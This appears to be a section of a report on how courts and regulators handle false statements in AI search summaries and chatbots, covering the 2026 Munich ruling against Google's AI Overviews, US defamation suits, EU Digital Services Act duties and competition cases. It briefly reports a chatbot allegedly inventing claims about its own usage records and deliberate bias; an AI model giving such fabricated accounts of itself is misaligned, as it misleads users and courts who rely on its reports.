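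Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that a search engine has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation, partly because Google can't check every page it lists and most of the web would be hard to use without search engines. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects an online service from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped to create.

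An AI summary contains other people's information in sentences that none of them wrote, so either rule could apply.

### A publisher mistaken for a scam

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making false claims about two companies in its AI Overviews. One was a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24. The other was its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

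In January, someone had searched for the shop's name together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices, including subscription traps and frequent name changes. It also included advice not to pay unjustified bills. Six days later, another overview also mentioned unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that customers couldn't remember.

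Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different company and mentioned neither publisher. Forrester calls this kind of mistake entity conflation.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the overview changed to include a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

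### Whether the words are Google's

The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements. They answered the question in their own words, arranged the material under headings that appeared on none of the cited pages, and gave advice. They also made claims that none of those pages contained. Only Google could influence the software that produced them.

Google replied that it was only displaying other people's information automatically. After the ruling, it said that AI Overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). This defence is weak when a claim appears on none of the cited pages, but stronger when the claim is an accurate paraphrase, as most of the claims that Xu and colleagues checked were.

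Under the Munich ruling, Google could also be liable for a summary that paraphrases a false accusation from a review site. Google pointed to customer reviews that complained of subscriptions paid for but never delivered. The court answered that anonymous reviews don't prove a claim true, and that Google had made the claims its own by rewording them. Because the claims could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were true, and it could not.

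Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users can check, but held that this doesn't excuse a false statement, just as a newspaper is responsible for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links. The Pew study supports the judges, since people in it hardly ever clicked a summary's sources.

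The court didn't have to decide what a prominent warning would have changed, because it found nothing in these overviews to suggest that they might be unreliable. A general notice that AI makes mistakes may be a weak defence, since it doesn't tell the reader which sentence is wrong, and the falsely accused company loses the customer with or without it.

The court gave two further reasons for treating AI Overviews differently from links. Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting their authors, and people can use the web without overviews. Excusing Google might also have left nobody responsible, because the publishers couldn't sue the law firm, which had never accused them of anything. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) counts this gap in the law as one of the ruling's three main grounds, along with the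 overviews' independent wording and their unsourced claims. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the court's theory of liability far from ordinary.

The court gave little weight to Google's right to free expression. It treated the charge of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly, but noted that an algorithm had produced the charge and that it did not express anyone's conviction. The charge was also based on false information.

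### What Google has to do

The ruling is an interim injunction. It bars eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awards no damages, but Google has to pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers did not need to show that anyone at Google was at fault, because German law doesn't require that for this kind of order.

The court refused to bar two other claims. One was that the publishers worked with a debt collection company, which the court did not consider damaging in itself. The other was that they sold subscriptions dishonestly and then used debt collectors. The court said this claim appeared in neither overview, although the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends by describing a "known scam" in almost the same words. Perhaps the judges read that sentence as describing the scam and not the publishers.

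The court also left open whether Google is liable from the moment a false overview appears or only after a complaint. This didn't affect the case because the publishers had complained. But in other cases, if liability starts only with a complaint, Google could show a falsehood for months without being liable, until the victim happened to find it and complained.

Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Other German courts don't have to follow a regional court's decision, so a ruling on appeal would carry more weight.

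### Three American suits

Microsoft faced a similar complaint earlier. Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran, has nearly the same name as Jeffrey Leon Battle, one of a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* describes how Bing combined their biographies in a short summary. According to the complaint, quoted by the law firm BCLP, the summary said the veteran had gone to prison for seditious conspiracy and linked to the other man's Wikipedia page. A notice said AI had generated the summary from several online sources. The veteran asked for money and the permanent removal of the false information.

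No court has decided whether Microsoft was responsible. In October 2024, a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration, a private procedure, and put the lawsuit on hold. BCLP comments that we may never know the outcome. Arbitration also gives others in Battle's position no precedent to rely on.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger case than most because it can point to lost sales. It says AI Overviews displayed a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that the claim appeared in none of the cited pages. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the company's account of a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google showed. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210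 million, but it would still have to prove that the overviews caused the losses. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the company's managers tried to correct the errors with Google's own tools before suing.

So far, the only ruling in the case is about which court should hear it. Google tried to move the case from state to federal court but applied almost three months after receiving the complaint, missing the 30-day deadline. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court.

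The third suit has gone further, but it concerns Google's chatbots rather than AI Overviews. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, lists 22 false statements from August to October 2025, including accusations of rape and a criminal record. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss the case. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had earlier brought a similar case against Meta and later dropped it.

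As a public figure, Starbuck has to prove "actual malice", which means that the particular people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The rule suits a newspaper, where an editor reads an article before printing it, but nobody at Google read these answers before the chatbot gave them. Starbuck's best argument is probably that he sent Google's legal department two letters before the statements appeared, though the court has not seen what the letters said.

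Some of his other evidence comes from the chatbot, which allegedly told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Adams accepted both claims as possible, because at this stage a Delaware court assumes that a plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win. The chatbot's statements are very weak evidence, because a language model usually has no access to usage records or to its developers' motives. A model asked to explain its bias may simply invent a plausible confession, much as Bing Chat invented corruption stories.

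Google relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. ChatGPT had shown warnings, the person who received the false statement hadn't believed it, and there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the answer would probably be false. Adams found that case different because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Google's argument about its warnings may still succeed once the court knows their wording and who saw them.

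### How far the courts have tested Section 230

None of these rulings decides whether Section 230 protects an AI-written answer. In Starbuck's case, Google argued only that he had not properly alleged damages, publication to other people, or actual malice. It accepted for the purposes of its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory. The Battle and Wolf River rulings were about procedure, and the Georgia court decided *Walters* on ordinary defamation law.

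The protection depends on who created the information. If an AI Overview quotes a defamatory sentence from a blog, Google can argue that the blogger provided it. That argument is much harder to make about Wolf River's complaint. If no cited page mentioned a lawsuit by the attorney general, it is hard to name anyone but Google who could have provided the claim.

Cases like Battle's fall in between. The software may take each fact from somebody else's page, but it adds the false link between them. American courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and in these cases the false link is what makes it unlawful.

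### The European duty to assess risks

A defamation suit needs someone whose reputation has suffered. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for an election, there is no such person, and the voters who miss the election may never find out why. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires very large services to look for such risks themselves.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Bing and Google Search. They must assess how their services could harm elections, public health, fundamental rights and other public interests, both at least once a year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. They must also take reasonable and effective steps to reduce the risks, and pay for an independent audit. A company can breach these duties through a poor assessment or inadequate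 safeguards, but not through a single false answer. The European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

On 14 March 2024, the European Commission asked Bing, Google Search and six social media and video platforms how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including false answers and the manipulation of voters. It was not satisfied with Bing's response. On 17 May, three weeks before the European elections, it sent Microsoft a legally binding request for internal documents and data about Copilot in Bing and an image generator. Microsoft had until 27 May to reply or risk a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover.

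These were requests for information, not findings that Bing had broken the law, and the Commission announced no such finding in the following year. A regulator can demand records that AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics could never have obtained, but the public learned little about their contents.

### Microsoft's "Low"

Microsoft rates the disinformation risks that remain on Bing after its safeguards, including risks to elections and public health, as "Low". Its reports describe credible safeguards, such as ranking by quality and restrictions on answers about elections, but contain much less evidence about how well the safeguards work. Bing intervened on 960,000 queries about Ukraine, but that count doesn't show whether the remaining answers were accurate.

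Outside tests give some reason for doubt. Copilot did badly on voting questions in October 2026, and Bing's summaries did badly on foreign propaganda in NPR's test. But neither test shows how often ordinary users in Europe receive a harmful answer.

A rating of "low" could be correct even for a service with a high error rate, if few people use it for important questions. Suppose 100,000 Europeans asked Bing how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers, the average for the seven products in the October test, contained an error that could make someone lose their vote. About 5,900 people would be at risk, or 59,000 if a million people asked. Microsoft knows how many people ask such questions, and it could have outsiders grade a random sample of the answers. Without these figures, readers have to take the rating on trust.

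### Competition cases

Publishers have mostly attacked AI summaries through competition law, because their main complaint is about lost traffic. This has gone badly in the United States, where Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the education company Chegg and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, at the end of September 2026. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, reports that the judge noted their claims rested on an "expectation" about Google's conduct and not on an agreement, and counts the ruling as the publishers' second major defeat of the year. According to Campbell (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*, neither company made a compelling case that Google was using its search monopoly as leverage.

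European authorities have been more receptive. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode. One of its concerns was that publishers could not refuse without risking their place in ordinary search. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gained the power to set special rules for Google's search business in October 2025. In January 2026, it proposed that publishers should be able to keep their work out of AI Overviews and that Google should properly attribute the work it uses.

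Competition cases do not require a chatbot's answers to be true, so readers might still get the wrong election date even if a publisher won every case.

### Which failures each remedy would reach

| Remedy | Failures it could reduce | Failures it would mostly miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | False accusations against people and companies | Wrong dates, missing medical caveats, propaganda about events |
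| Audits with access to data | Frequent errors on any subject, and poor safeguards | One-off errors about private people |
| Labelling | Errors in answers that readers have time and reason to check | Plausible errors that readers don't suspect |
| Publisher opt-outs | Unwanted use of a publisher's work | False answers based on other pages |

Liability gives companies the strongest incentive to prevent errors, but it covers only a narrow class of them. It could also suppress true statements. If Google has to prove every damaging claim it takes from customer reviews, it may find it cheapest to show no overview of complaints about any company, including those that do swindle customers. Readers would still have the links, so they would lose less than if Google had to remove the reviews themselves. Limiting liability to errors that continue after a complaint would reduce this risk. But the victim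 would first have to discover the error, and because the answers vary, Google would have to look for other wordings of the reported claim.

Labels are easy to add, but a general notice that AI wrote the text barely affected trust in Li and Aral's experiment. Marking doubtful numbers, as in the car experiment, helps only when the model assigns low confidence to the wrong number.

Opt-outs address a real grievance but could make answers worse if the best newspapers withdraw. Paying the newspapers that stay might prevent this, though a small local newspaper would have little bargaining power.

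Audits cover the widest range of failures, including those with no identifiable victim. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers apply for data that companies don't publish. The most useful records would be a random sample of real questions, each with the search queries, the passages the model received and the final answer. With these, researchers could have found out why Bing Chat put the Freie Wähler at 4%. An audit doesn't correct errors by itself, so a regulator would have to be willing to act on the results.
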